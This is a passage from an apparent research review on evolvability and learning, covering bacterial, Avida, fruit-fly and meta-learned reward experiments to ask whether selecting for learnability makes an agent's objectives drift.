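The authors call their selection regime contrived, and conditions this strict are probably rare in nature. All four groups would have died out early if extinct lineages had not been replaced. The authors argue that bacteria facing an immune system experience something similar, and many such bacteria do have genes with mutable repeats. Still, only one of the four groups evolved the local switch, while two evolved general mutability. General mutability is probably easier to evolve, since any one of many different mutations can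 break a repair gene.

Even the local switch affected other traits. In the six-day periods when mat-formers had to give rise to the other type, 21% of switches through the repeat came with mutations elsewhere, compared with 6% of other switches. Some of these mutations were beneficial. Barnett and colleagues think cells that switched early had more time to adapt in other ways. Making one trait easier to change can therefore speed up change in other traits without raising their mutation rates.

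### Familiar and unfamiliar environments

The difference between local and general mutability also appears in simulations, where researchers can examine every possible mutant. Kumawat, Lalejini and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change*, used Avida, a virtual world of computer programs that copy themselves with occasional errors. Programs that performed certain logical operations got more processing time and so reproduced faster. For about 30,000 generations, the researchers alternated between two environments, each of which penalised the operations that the other rewarded.

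At the end, the researchers took the most common program in each population, made all of its single and double mutants (more than three million), and counted those perfectly suited to the other environment. This table gives the median count for each schedule when the mutation rate was fixed.

| Environment during evolution | Mutants suited to the other environment |
|---|---|
| Constant | 1 |
| Alternating about every 300 generations | 4,556 |
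| Alternating about every 30 generations | 45,802.5 |
| Changing at random about every 30 generations | 16 |

The random schedule drew from 64 possible environments and changed as often as the schedule that produced the most evolvable programs. The same environments therefore had to recur, not just change often, to put useful variants within reach.

In other runs, Kumawat and colleagues let the mutation rate evolve as well. From a starting rate of 0.001, it fell to a median of about 0.000007 in the constant environment but stayed near 0.0009 when the environment alternated every 30 generations. Random environmental change also kept mutation rates high. The researchers then gave the evolved programs 127 new tasks. Over many generations of further evolution, programs from the 30-generation schedule evolved to perform a median of about 42 of them, compared with 30 for the original ancestor.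 Programs whose mutation rate had been fixed did about equally well whatever their history. When the researchers gave these programs the evolved mutation rates, the differences between schedules reappeared.

So the programs had two kinds of evolvability. Having useful mutants nearby helped when they returned to a familiar environment, while a high mutation rate helped in a new one. The second kind is more worrying for values because it does not depend on which traits need to change. A lineage that faces unpredictable demands might acquire a general tendency to mutate, and its objective would then be subject to mutation like any other trait. However, Avida's organisms reproduce asexually and cannot sense their environment, and Kumawat and colleagues set up the rewards so that no program could do well in both environments at once. An organism that could sense which operations were rewarded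 might simply perform those.

*The variability of evolvability* (Petak, Frati and colleagues, 2025) describes simulated organisms that had such a cue. Each organism was a row of cells whose genes switched one another on and off, producing a two-dimensional pattern as it developed. Its fitness depended on how closely that pattern matched a target, which alternated between two patterns. The starting state of the cells changed with the target, so an organism could in principle use that state to produce the right pattern each time. The researchers tested 105 pairs of targets and studied 15 of them in detail.

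In two of the 15 pairs of environments, populations became more evolvable, in that a growing share of their offspring were fitter than their parents after each change. In two others, populations evolved plasticity instead, so that one genotype could produce both patterns. Some genotypes produced the right pattern even from starting states they had never encountered. In many pairs, evolvability did not rise by any of the study's measures. Petak and colleagues conclude that evolvability depends heavily on the fitness landscape, the map from genotypes to fitness, and that the schedule of environmental change alone does not predict it. Results from a single pair of environments, such as those of Kumawat and colleagues, are therefore hard to generalise.

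The results for robustness were more consistent. Across the 15 pairs, mutated offspring resembled their parents more closely in populations from changing environments than in populations from constant ones. Petak and colleagues suggest that a population has to find a broad fitness peak, where small mutations do little harm, if it is to still be near that peak when the environment returns. In at least some pairs, the remaining variation was mostly in the parts of the pattern where the two targets differed. If objectives evolved in the same way, those worth having in every environment would become more stable, and only the others would become easier to change.

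### Evolvability without pressure to adapt

Evolvability can also rise without being useful. In *Evolvability Is Inevitable*, Lehman and Stanley (2013) defined evolvability in terms of diversity and built a model in which no organism was better than another. Each organism occupied a square on a grid of possible niches, or ways of life. Its evolvability was its chance of moving to a neighbouring square in each generation. This chance started at 5% and mutated slowly up or down.

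In a population of fixed size, average evolvability across all organisms stayed flat, as expected. But the average across occupied niches rose, because the organisms most likely to move had spread out while the others stayed crowded near the starting square. After 3,000 generations, a lineage with a constant 8% chance of moving per generation would typically be about 15 steps from the start, and one with a 3% chance about nine. Someone who sampled one organism from each niche would wrongly conclude that the population had become more evolvable.

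Lehman and Stanley then changed the model so that every organism had two offspring, but each niche could hold only five organisms. Organisms that reached an empty niche could now multiply, and average evolvability across the whole population rose. The result also held for simulated robots whose niche was the place where they ended up in a maze. Lehman and Stanley would expect no increase in a world that started full, because the effect needs empty niches. Still, this is the clearest case here of changeability spreading without any benefit in competition. If objectives determined where organisms lived, lineages with changeable objectives might spread in the same way, as long as the new objectives did not kill them.

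Individual mutations can similarly make later improvements more likely. *Mutations that enhance evolvability may open doors to faster adaptation* (Ogbunugafor, 2023) discusses Andreas Wagner's analysis of thousands of variants of a bacterial protein and a yeast RNA molecule. Both datasets contained more such mutations than randomised versions did, but this is not evidence that selection caused the excess, which may be a by-product of how mutations interact in these molecules.

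Palmer and Feldman object to the whole emphasis on evolvability, because it doesn't predict which lineages will last. A lineage may produce excellent new variants and still die out, either because its current members can't survive the present or because it produces too many harmful variants as well. They propose k-survivability, the probability that a lineage which is alive now will still exist k generations later:

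$$S_k(t)=P\left(n_{t+k}>0\mid n_t>0\right)$$

where n is the number of living members. It takes account of harmful variation as well as useful variation, and of a lineage's present state. In their simulation with a constant environment, the lowest mutation rates should win eventually if the population is infinite. With 10,000 organisms, lineages with low rates tended to die out before they found the right form, and the lineage that mutated once in 1,000 copies won.

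A lineage can also survive change without becoming more changeable itself. When Palmer and Feldman switched mutation off and let organisms migrate between 16 separate areas, lineages with a migration rate of about 1/T did best, just as the best mutation rate had been about 1/T. These lineages coped by moving to areas that suited them. An animal with fixed desires could likewise move to where it can satisfy them, so even strong selection for coping with change need not make desires less stable.

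### What a larger mutation size gives up

Frans and Witkowski tested whether selection for present fitness can increase evolvability when evolvability has no effect on present fitness. Each genome in their simplest experiment consists of two numbers, X and R. Fitness is equal to X, and R sets how much X changes between parent and offspring:

$$X' = X + 1.05^{R}\,z_1, \qquad R' = R + z_2$$

where z₁ and z₂ are random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. They compared three ways of choosing survivors from generations of 1,000 offspring. In the population version, many genomes survived, and the fitter ones became more common. In the greedy version, only the single fittest genome survived. In the random version, fitness made no difference.

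R rose steadily in the population version and showed no clear trend in the other two. The formula suggests why greedy selection had no effect on R. The change in X depends on the parent's R, and under greedy selection all offspring have the same parent, so the fittest offspring's R differs from the parent's only by random change. When parents with different values of R coexist, those with high R produce more of the fittest offspring, who inherit it, so high R spreads along with the successful values of X it helps to produce.

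At R = 0, the offspring of one parent differ in X with a standard deviation of 1. At R = 50, this rises to 1.05⁵⁰, or about 11.5. The best of 1,000 offspring then exceeds its parent by about 37 on average, compared with about 3.2 at R = 0. But X no longer passes faithfully from parent to offspring. If X stood for what an organism pursued, offspring at R = 50 would pursue something quite different from their parents, and selection would have favoured this. R itself, by contrast, changes by the same amount per generation however high it is.

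X is a poor model of an objective, though, because more of it is always better. At any R, half the offspring are worse than their parent, but selection discards them, and there is no limit to how much better the other half can be. If fitness were instead −X², the best value would be X = 0. The offspring of a parent at X = 0 would then be less fit than their parent by an average of 1 unit at R = 0 and about 130 units at R = 50, so selection would push R down.

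Frans and Witkowski found this in a second experiment, in which genomes occupied positions on a map where areas of zero fitness separated squares of high fitness. When the fitness of each square stayed constant, the genomes evolved to mutate as little as possible. When the researchers reshuffled the fitness values every few generations, the genomes evolved so that many offspring stayed in place and others landed 9 or 10 units away, the distance to the next square.

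Frans and Witkowski's last experiment is closer to an artificial agent. The genome was a neural network that controlled a two-jointed robot arm, with a separate mutation size for each module of the network. The arm had to reach a target that moved every 50 generations. They then gave the evolved networks a new target and let them adapt for another 50 generations. In the population version, the average network scored −2.97 and the best −2.96 (closer to zero is better). A population that started from scratch averaged −9.98, but its best network reached −2.24. Selection for coping with new targets had mostly reduced mutation, which made offspring reliable but probably kept one module from improving further. We can't tell from this experiment whether modules that represented the target changed more than those that moved the arm, which is the comparison that would be relevant to values.

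### Would an objective be one of the traits that change?

Evolvability in animals seems to have depended on keeping much of their biology fixed. *The Theory of Facilitated Variation* (Gerhart and Kirschner, 2007) proposes that most new animal traits of the last half-billion years came from using old components in new combinations, amounts and places. The components hardly changed. About 79% of mouse genes have sequences that date from before the Cambrian period, when most major animal groups appeared, and the protein actin is 91% identical in yeast and humans. Many processes rely on such genes, so most mutations in them are harmful.

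Gerhart and Kirschner argue that these fixed components make the rest of the animal easier to change, partly through what they call weak linkage. A typical core process can already produce its whole response but inhibits itself until a signal lifts the inhibition. The signal carries little information and needn't resemble the response chemically, so a small genetic change can connect a new signal to an old response.

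Their theory covers anatomy and physiology, so extending it to motives is speculative. Still, an objective that directs learning has something in common with a core process because, as Batali and Grundy argued, an animal with a faulty objective will learn harmful behaviour. Weak linkage would also suggest that the cues that trigger a motive are more likely to change than the motive itself. Hunger could stay much the same for millions of years while the smells and sights that arouse it changed from species to species. A record of what those species ate would then show change, even though their motive for eating had stayed the same.

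An objective would resemble the bacterial switch only under narrower conditions. Suppose the maze agents from earlier are rewarded for red objects for 30 generations, then for blue ones for the next 30, and so on. If the agents can't find out which colour is rewarded, selection should favour lineages that mutate easily between valuing red and valuing blue. If they can find out, a fixed objective of seeking whichever colour is rewarded works just as well, much like the plastic genotypes of Petak and colleagues. Most animals and most meta-trained agents get at least some feedback of this kind, so the switch is a weak precedent for changeable values in systems that can learn.

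General mutability is a better one. Two of the three surviving groups in the bacterial experiment evolved it, and Avida programs did better on unfamiliar tasks because of it. It would affect an objective even if every environment favored the same one. In the earlier model of a weakly selected starting value, 300 times as many mutations of the same size would multiply the noise by the square root of 300, or about 17. Separate lineages that had differed by about 0.23 would then differ by about 4. Strong selection on the objective would limit this divergence, so the objectives most at risk are those that already have little effect on fitness, whether because of masking or some other cause.

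How far this applies to artificial systems depends partly on whether they have one setting for changeability or many. If a genome has a separate mutation size for each module, as the robot arm's does, its objective can stay fixed while its skills vary, provided the two are in different modules. A system that applies the same large changes to all its parameters will change its objective along with its skills.

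Even general mutability would not make an individual's objective unstable. In these experiments, mutations switched cellulose production on and off across generations of bacteria, not within an individual's lifetime. For an objective to change within a lifetime, learning has to be able to change it, and selection for mutable genes does not by itself make that possible.

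## When animals inherit a preference and when they learn it

An animal can inherit a preference or learn it. If selection for better learners tended to weaken inherited preferences, that would support the argument that optimizing for learnability can cause drift. Biologists have a simple theory of when learning should replace an inherited preference, and they have tested parts of it by breeding fruit flies for dozens of generations.

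### When learning pays

Most biologists expect learning to evolve where the environment changes, but Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo (2019), in *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment*, point out that "change" means different things in different models. In 1991 the ecologist David Stephens argued that learning benefits an animal when conditions differ between generations but stay fairly steady within its lifetime. If conditions also change quickly within a lifetime, what an animal learns soon goes out of date.

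Stephens and Aimee Dunlap later developed a model with two separate quantities. The fixity of the best action, f, is the share of generations in which the usual best action is still best. The reliability of experience, r, is the chance that an animal's experience points to the action that is actually best.

Suppose a fly can lay its eggs on orange or on pineapple, and orange is better in a fraction f of generations. A fly that always chooses orange is right with probability f, and a fly that always follows its experience is right with probability r. A fly that weighed both kinds of evidence could do no better than the better of these two. When experience points to orange, the two agree. When experience points to pineapple, the odds that pineapple really is better are

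$$\frac{(1-f)\,r}{f\,(1-r)}$$

and these are above 1 only if r is greater than f. So experience is worth following only when it is more reliable than the inherited preference, and by enough to cover the cost of learning.

The table gives the average number of eggs, out of 100, that end up on the better fruit. Learning costs the fly five eggs.

| Fixity of the best action | Reliability of experience | Inherited preference | Learning |
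|---|---|---|---|
| High (0.9) | High (0.8) | 90 | 75 |
| High (0.9) | Low (0.5) | 90 | 45 |
| Low (0.6) | High (0.8) | 60 | 75 |
| Low (0.6) | Low (0.5) | 60 | 45 |

Learning wins in only one of the four cases. In the last row the inherited preference is wrong in 40% of generations and still does better, because experience is no better than a coin toss. A changeable environment therefore doesn't by itself select for learned preferences. (Averages understate the danger of a fixed preference somewhat. Success multiplies across generations, so one generation in which every egg is in the wrong place can end a lineage.)

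Learning also has to work before selection can improve it. In *A neural network model for the evolution of learning in changing environments*, simulated animals gave up foraging time to learn. Learning persisted under a wide range of conditions because better choices made up for the lost time. But the researchers had to fix the learning period at 20 episodes for the first 10,000 generations. Otherwise the period could shrink towards zero, because the early networks were too disorganised to benefit from learning.

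### Breeding flies that learn

Dunlap and Stephens tested their model on fruit flies with a method that Versace (2015) describes in *Experimental evolution, behavior and genetics*. Female flies first encounter two foods with different smells or colours, one of which contains an aversive substance such as bitter quinine. Later they choose where to lay their eggs, guided only by the smell or colour. The experimenters choose which eggs to raise as the next generation, so they can control both how often the best choice changes and how well the early experience predicts it.

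In the first experiment in *Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory* (Dunlap-Lehtilä, 2009), populations evolved for 30 generations under different combinations of fixity and reliability. Learning evolved under some combinations and non-learning under others, and predicting which would evolve required both quantities. This supports the model's main claim that only some kinds of environmental change favour learning.

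The second experiment, published in 2014, was about prepared learning, the tendency of animals to learn some associations much more easily than others. In a classic case from 1966, rats learned to avoid a sweet drink that was followed by illness but not one that was followed by a shock to the feet. Biologists had long attributed such differences to evolutionary history, but Dunlap told the University of Missouri–St. Louis (UMSL 2014) that earlier explanations were "nothing more than Monday morning quarterbacking". In populations of flies, she and Stephens varied separately how reliably smell and colour predicted which food to avoid. After 40 generations, flies from populations with reliable smells learned better about smell than about colour, and flies from populations with reliable colours did the reverse.

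So selection can adjust both how much an animal learns and what it learns about. Two experiments at the University of Fribourg tested more directly whether such selection also weakens an inherited preference.

### What happened to the inherited preference

The Fribourg flies started with a slight inherited preference for orange, where they laid about 58% of their eggs. In the first experiment in Mery (2003), *Experimental Evolutionary Biology of Learning in Drosophila melanogaster*, eight populations of 150 flies spent three hours each generation with orange and pineapple jelly, one of which contained quinine. They then spent six hours with fresh jelly without quinine. The next generation came from eggs laid in the last three hours on the fruit that had not contained quinine. Because the bitter fruit alternated between generations, a fixed preference for either fruit would help only every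 other generation, while flies that remembered which fruit was bitter would do well in every generation. Eight control populations were treated the same way but without quinine.

From about generation 15, the selected flies clearly avoided whichever fruit had been bitter. In later tests they responded to a single 45-minute exposure, whereas controls needed 135 to 225 minutes, depending on the fruit. The selected flies also still avoided the fruit three hours after training, but controls had stopped avoiding it by two hours.

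However, flies that had never encountered quinine chose much as their ancestors had, so selection for faster learning and longer memory had not changed the average inherited preference. This counts against the idea that better learning quickly erodes inherited preferences, but it is a weak test of masking. Selection alternately favoured orange and pineapple in both the experimental and control populations, so neither faced steady pressure on the preference. Masking would also mainly widen the differences between separate populations, which an average can hide.

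In the second experiment, reported in *The Effect of Learning on Experimental Evolution of Resource Preference in Drosophila* (Mery and Kawecki, 2004), the best choice never changed. Mery and Kawecki always bred some fly populations from eggs laid on orange and others from eggs laid on pineapple. In half of the populations in each group, the flies could first learn which fruit to avoid, because the wrong fruit contained quinine for the first three hours. The other half were never exposed to quinine and could improve only by inheriting a stronger preference.

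Populations selected for orange evolved a weaker inherited preference for it when they had the opportunity to learn than when they didn't, as masking predicts, but populations selected for pineapple evolved a stronger one when they could learn. After 46 generations, untrained flies from the pineapple populations without the opportunity to learn laid 41–43% of their eggs on pineapple, almost the same share as at the start. Untrained flies from the four surviving pineapple populations that could learn laid 45–52% of their eggs on it. Populations that learned better also tended to have a stronger inherited preference for pineapple, although with so few populations this could be chance.

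The pineapple difference was statistically significant at generation 23. An insecticide accident at generation 27 killed 14 of the 39 populations, which makes the later comparisons less certain. At generation 46, the difference was significant only when the analysis combined two test periods.

Mery gives the same explanation as for the simulations, that learning speeds up selection when it widens the fitness gap and slows selection when it narrows the gap. It is less clear why learning had opposite effects with pineapple and orange. Mery and Kawecki suggest that flies may like to lay eggs where others have laid them, which could have outweighed a slight preference for pineapple in a population that mostly used orange.

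The flies also evolved better learning when the same fruit was best in every generation, which the simple payoff table doesn't predict. The table assumes that an animal can inherit a complete preference for the usual best action, but these flies started far from one. If pineapple is always best, a fly that lays 42% of its eggs on it misplaces the other 58%, so even modest learning can help. Learning might lose this advantage if the inherited preference became strong enough, but after almost 50 generations that preference was still far below 100%.

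### What better learning cost

Selection for better learning left larvae less able to compete for scarce food. Mery placed ten eggs from a selected or control population in a vial with ten eggs from a standard laboratory strain, and counted the survivors. Larvae from selected and control populations survived equally well when yeast was plentiful, but those from the selected populations did worse when it was scarce. Crossing separate populations didn't remove this difference, so inbreeding wasn't the cause.

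Flies that evolved better learning also had shorter lives, and flies bred for delayed ageing learned less well, as did flies bred to tolerate poor food as larvae. *Learning ability and longevity* (Burger, Kolß and colleagues, 2008) describes the trade-off between learning and lifespan as symmetrical, and Kawecki's *Evolutionary Ecology of Learning* reviews the evidence in both directions.

The larval disadvantage differs from the toy model's penalty for learning, which restored selection on the starting value. A fly that is able to learn has the disadvantage whether or not it ever learns anything, so this selects against learning ability and does little to favour a better starting preference. In another of Mery's experiments, flies that faced a learning task every day laid fewer eggs than similar flies with nothing to learn, which is closer to the toy model's penalty. If a fly born with the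 right preference has less to learn, such a penalty should favour inheriting the preference.

### Learning a cue and learning what is good

A preference for orange may not be a value. A fly might like orange for its own sake, or it might in effect inherit a guess that orange is a good place for eggs. The aversion to quinine is a better candidate for a value, because it directs what the fly learns. In the earlier model with two inherited numbers, the preference for orange corresponds to the starting disposition θ, and the aversion to quinine corresponds to the evaluation v.

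In Mery's measurements, selection for learning didn't change the flies' aversion to quinine. From the first generation, flies laid less than 2% of their eggs on food with quinine, and this didn't change during the experiment. With enough training, control flies learned to avoid the bitter fruit as strongly as selected flies did, which suggests that quinine was an equally effective punishment for both. The initial aversion was so strong that an increase would have been hard to detect, but a substantial decrease would have been noticeable.

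The improvement in learning also extended to smells and shaking, which had played no part in the flies' selection. Kawecki reports that the selected flies were better at learning to avoid a smell paired with violent shaking, and remembered the association better a day later. They had become better at learning from unpleasant events, but there was no sign that what they found unpleasant had changed.

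The design of the experiment made this outcome likely. A fly that didn't mind quinine would have learned nothing from it, so selection would have worked against it. The same goes for the experiments of Dunlap and Stephens, which changed how readily flies connected quinine with a smell or a colour while quinine stayed something to avoid. All of these experiments therefore concern learning which cue signals a good or bad thing. None selected for flies whose underlying likes and dislikes were easier to change, as value drift would require.

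The line between a cue and a good is less sharp than this suggests, because animals can come to want the cue itself. *The power of associative learning and the ontogeny of optimal behaviour* models this with a process called chaining. When situation S leads to situation S′, the learned value w of S moves towards the total value of what follows it. A simplified form of the rule is

$$w_S \leftarrow w_S + \alpha\,(u_{S'} + w_{S'} - w_S)$$

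where u is the value that S′ has by inheritance, and α is the learning rate. Take a dog that hears a tin being opened before each meal. If food has an inherited value of 1 and α is 0.1, the learned value of the sound rises from 0 to about 0.65 after ten meals. The creak of the cupboard that holds the tins can then acquire value from the sound, and so on back along the chain.

An animal that learns this way can come to work for things that evolution never made attractive. But in this model the learned values depend on the inherited ones. If the food stops coming, the sound loses half its value in about seven trials. Evolution can also shape the learning parameters so that members of a species reliably learn to value much the same things. The model can represent prepared learning as a higher α for some kinds of cue than for others.

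For learning to cause value drift here, it would have to change the inherited preference, u, or the learned preference, w, would have to persist without any inherited preference supporting it. Fly breeders could test for this. Suppose quinine marked the safe food in some generations and the dangerous food in others, and flies could use sugar to learn which. Selection would then favour flies that could learn to reverse their dislike of quinine. If trained flies kept seeking quinine long after the sugar was removed, learning would have given them a lasting new taste. If they soon avoided it again, quinine would have been only a cue. Even in this design, the flies must remain attracted to sugar, because they need some way to evaluate food in order to learn.

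### Have humans left evolution's objective?

Humans learn more than any other animal, and many people use contraception to have sex without having children. Some writers on AI risk take this as evidence that a powerful learner can abandon the objective that shaped it. One of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky, argues that people stopped serving reproductive fitness long after they took up farming, when technology advanced very fast, people began to reflect on themselves more, and culture came to shape them more strongly. The best evidence for this side is the low birth rate in many rich countries, where people could feed and house more children than their ancestors could but have too few to replace themselves.

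The other side replies that humans never pursued reproductive fitness. Selection gave them several separate desires, including to have sex, have children and look after them, eat, form attachments and spend time with others. People still have all these desires but satisfy them differently. A computer game, for example, satisfies an old taste for stories, competition and getting good at something.

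The strongest evidence on this side is that people limited their families long before modern contraception. Among the Ayoreo, foragers in Bolivia, the anthropologists Bugos and McCarthy recorded 141 births, of which 54 ended in infanticide. The Tapirapé of central Brazil allowed three children per family. Foragers generally have fewer children than neighbouring farmers, whose children soon become useful workers. So people seem to have always weighed children against other things, and low birth rates today may come from the same weighing under new conditions. The wish for children has not disappeared either. In a 2022 survey, 22% of respondents neither had nor wanted children, so a large majority had them or might want them.

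This evidence makes it hard to maintain that contraception gave people a new objective, but it doesn't show that their behaviour still serves reproductive fitness. A forager who could carry only one small child may have raised more surviving offspring by limiting births, but the same can hardly be true of a wealthy couple who stop at one. In the more careful version of the first argument, people also keep their old desires, which now have different consequences. The two sides then mostly agree about what people want, and disagree about whether to describe the result as a failure.

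*A teleofunctional account of evolutionary mismatch* distinguishes the function of a learned behaviour from the function of the mechanism that produces it. If an animal repeats a behaviour because it brought a reward, the behaviour's immediate function is to get that reward, however strange or new the behaviour is. The learning mechanism has a further function, which is to produce behaviours with the features that made the mechanism spread in the past. On this account, sex with contraception can fulfil its immediate function while the mechanism that guides people towards it fails at its further function.

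Drift would require the desires themselves to have changed. Modern contraception has been widespread for only two or three generations, which is too little time for much genetic change, so the inherited drives must be nearly the same as before. When old drives don't match a new environment, the goal is wrong but stable. Such a mismatch doesn't require much learning either. When moths circle a lamp, their way of steering no longer does what it evolved to do, and learning isn't thought to be the cause.

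People who acquire an aim that overrides their evolved drives and keep it without any reward would be better evidence of drift in humans. Possible examples are lifelong celibacy and fasting to death for a cause. Defenders of stable drives can answer that such people gain respect or a sense of belonging. If so, the aim should weaken once these are gone, as the dog's interest in the tin would. Some people persist alone and unthanked, but many of them expect a reward after death or believe that they are saving others. Their behaviour would then come from an ordinary desire combined with an unusual belief. To count as drift, the aim would also have to persist after they lost that belief.

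## Inner rewards selected because they teach well

An animal that wants food and sex may reproduce more successfully than one that wants only offspring, because it has less to work out for itself. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned this idea into a search that a computer can run, and Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, developed it further. In their framework the outer loop doesn't choose the animal's behaviour. It chooses the reward from which the animal learns:

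$$R^{*}=\arg\max_{R}\;\mathbb{E}_{E\sim P}\;\mathbb{E}_{h\sim\langle A(R),\,E\rangle}\big[F(h)\big]$$

A is the learner, R is the reward built into it, and E is an environment drawn from a distribution P. The learner's life in that environment produces a history h, and F is the fitness of that history. The best reward, R\*, is the one that gives the highest average fitness.

The search includes a reward for exactly what F measures, so R\* can never do worse than this fitness-based reward. With unlimited time, memory and computing power, a learner could work out everything that leads to fitness from this reward alone, and no other reward would help it. A limited learner can do better with a reward for something else, because it may die before it discovers what leads to fitness or be unable to represent it.

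### Thirst, boxes and worms

In the 2009 experiment, an agent lived for 75,000 steps on a 6 × 6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rose by one for each step it wasn't hungry. Water added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent couldn't eat. The corners changed between lifetimes, so each agent had to learn where food and water were. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, and every one that beat the best fitness-based reward penalized thirst. Fitness peaked when a hungry agent's reward was 0.04 lower if it was also thirsty. With a much larger penalty, agents drank so much that they ate too little.

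A second experiment replaced the food and water with two boxes. A closed box always contained food, but the food escaped one step after the agent opened the box, and an open box closed after ten steps on average. In one version, though, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 of the agent's 20,000 steps. The best of 54,000 reward functions gave a hungry agent −0.01 when a box was half-open and −0.05 otherwise. Agents with this reward therefore spent the first 10,000 steps opening boxes, so they were ready when food appeared. They moved back and forth between the two boxes, while agents with the best fitness-based reward mostly waited beside one.

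The largest effect appeared when a bird searched three corridors for a worm. After the bird ate, a new worm appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors, and the bird couldn't see the worm until it reached that end. The bird planned ahead using a model of the world that left out where it had already looked. Singh and colleagues compared three rewards over lifetimes of 10,000 steps.

| Reward | Worms eaten |
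|---|---|
| Eating only | 1 |
| None (random movement) | 61 |
| Eating, plus a bonus for actions not taken recently | 409 |

When rewarded only for eating, the bird kept expecting food where it had found food before, and got stuck. The best reward weighted the variety bonus at 0.989 and eating at only 0.147.

In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) then let the bird see the worm but varied the limit on how many steps ahead it could plan. At intermediate depths the bonus for variety helped, in some cases as much as two extra steps of planning would have. At a depth of eight or more the bird could always plan its way to the worm, and no reward did better than a reward for eating. They conjecture that, in general, an agent without limits never gains from having goals that differ from its designer's.

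The best reward thus depends on the learner as much as on its world. If a developer improves an agent's planning but keeps its old reward, the agent may have a preference that only made sense for its predecessor.

### A key, a door and fifty days

An example shows how much a short life matters. Each day an agent picks up one of ten objects and then tries one of ten doors. One object is a key, and one door leads to a meal but opens only if the agent has the key. The right object and the right door stay the same within a life and differ between lives. The agent repeats any choice that brought a reward and otherwise guesses at random. Its fitness is the number of meals it eats.

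If only meals are rewarding, the agent has to guess both choices correctly on the same day, which has a chance of 1 in 100. If the key is rewarding too, the agent can find the key first and then search for the door with the key in hand. The chance of having found the meal by day t is

$$P_{\text{meals}}(t)=1-0.99^{t},\qquad P_{\text{keys, meals}}(t)=1-0.9^{\,t+1}-0.1\,(t+1)\,0.9^{\,t}$$

Adding up these chances over all the days of a life gives the expected number of meals.

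| What the agent finds rewarding | Meals in 50 days | Meals in 5,000 days |
|---|---|---|
| Meals only | 10.9 | 4,901 |
| Keys and meals | 32.3 | 4,982 |

The reward for keys triples the agent's fitness in a short life but adds less than 2% in a long one, because a long-lived agent would have found the meal anyway. An outer loop that scores short lives therefore selects strongly for agents that find keys rewarding.

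Now suppose that someone leaves the door unlocked and the days become so short that the agent has time to pick up the key or go to the door, but not both. Let a key be worth k to the agent and a meal 1. If k is 0.5, the agent goes to the door and eats every day, but if k is 2, it picks up the key every day and never eats. Further learning won't correct this, because the agent learns only from its own rewards.

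Yet both agents average 32.3 meals in the original world, as does an agent with any other positive k. The outer loop determined that the agent should like keys, but not how much it should like them compared with meals. That part of its objective is unconstrained, though it doesn't drift. Selection fixes the relative strength of two desires only if they compete during training. In the thirst experiment, drinking took time away from eating, so selection kept the penalty for thirst within a narrow range.

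### Learned rewards

Singh and colleagues tried one reward function after another, which limited them to very simple ones. Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010), in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, instead improved the reward in small steps during the agent's life. *Automatic Reward Design via Learning Motivation-Consistent Intrinsic Rewards* (2022) lists several later methods, including one that evolved inner rewards based on points in a game.

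In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2019), Zheng, Oh and colleagues made the reward a neural network with a memory of everything the agent had seen, done and earned in its life. The agent starts each life with a new random policy (its rule for choosing actions), so only the reward network carries over. The agent learns from the network's output, and the outer loop then adjusts the network to increase the task reward the agent earns over its whole life.

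In one of their gridworlds, the agent had to find an invisible goal that stayed in the same place for 200 episodes. The learned reward encouraged it to visit new places until it found the goal, and then to go straight there. Two standard curiosity rewards designed by researchers kept the agent exploring after it found the goal. (*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that existing inner rewards of this general kind still have characteristic failure modes.) In another gridworld, object B was always bad, while A and C varied in value from life to life. The learned reward steered the agent away from B, had it try A and C once each, and then favoured whichever turned out better.

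Zheng and colleagues describe the reward network as containing knowledge of "what" to do, and a policy as containing knowledge of "how" to do it. To test this, they reversed the agent's controls, swapping left with right and up with down. New agents still learned well from the old reward network. Policies from two standard meta-learning methods, Finn and colleagues' algorithm and one other, did poorly because they had been trained on the old controls. The reward also worked for agents with a different learning algorithm. With the original controls, however, the other method did better than the learned reward because its policy already encoded how to move around.

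The network that Zheng and colleagues trained is a value in the sense used earlier, because it determines what the agent's learning moves towards. It also acts partly as a learning rule, because it determines when the agent should explore and when it should settle.

Their last gridworld comes closest to selecting for changeable values. The rewards for A and C swapped every 250 episodes. The learned reward turned negative a few episodes before a swap, even though the agent was still collecting the better object. This made the agent's choices more random, and it adapted to the swap faster than agents with other rewards. So an outer loop that scored adaptation over the agent's whole lifetime produced an agent whose preference for an object weakened shortly before the rewards changed.

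Whether the agent's values changed depends on whether we locate them in its policy or its reward network. The policy came to favour a different object. The reward network stayed the same throughout the agent's life, but its output depended on what had happened so far, much as a fixed desire leads to different choices when beliefs change. Stopping the swaps would test whether the network was responding to evidence. If it was, it would soon stop penalising the agent for staying with the better object. If it kept penalising a good choice every 250 episodes, the outer loop would have trained it to push the agent to switch on a schedule, even when switching no longer helped.

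### Learned learning rules

An outer loop can also select the procedure by which an agent learns. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* describes an early version that discovered both what an agent should predict and how it should learn from its predictions. In *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) did this on a much larger scale, training a population of agents, each in its own environment, with one shared "meta-network". The meta-network takes in an agent's predictions and rewards and produces the loss that the agent then reduces by changing its policy and predictions. The outer loop adjusts the meta-network so that agents perform better.

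They trained one rule, Disco57, on 57 Atari games, and it worked without further adjustment on two sets of games it had never encountered. Training on those games as well produced Disco103. Across several benchmarks, the discovered rules matched or beat the best hand-designed ones. Nobody had specified what the agents' predictions should mean, but some turned out to concern upcoming large rewards or how random the agent's choices would soon become. Such work is becoming more common, and *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares different ways of doing it.

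Oh and colleagues' method discovers a learning rule. The environment still supplies the reward, so an agent placed in a new game learns to score points in that game. But because the meta-network defines the whole loss for the policy, it could in principle push agents towards something that usually accompanied reward in the training games, such as novelty, even if it brings no reward in the new one. A researcher could test for this by giving agents a game in which novelty and reward conflict, and checking whether those trained with the discovered rule give up novelty as readily as those trained with a hand-designed rule.

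### When the outer loop overrides a short-sighted reward

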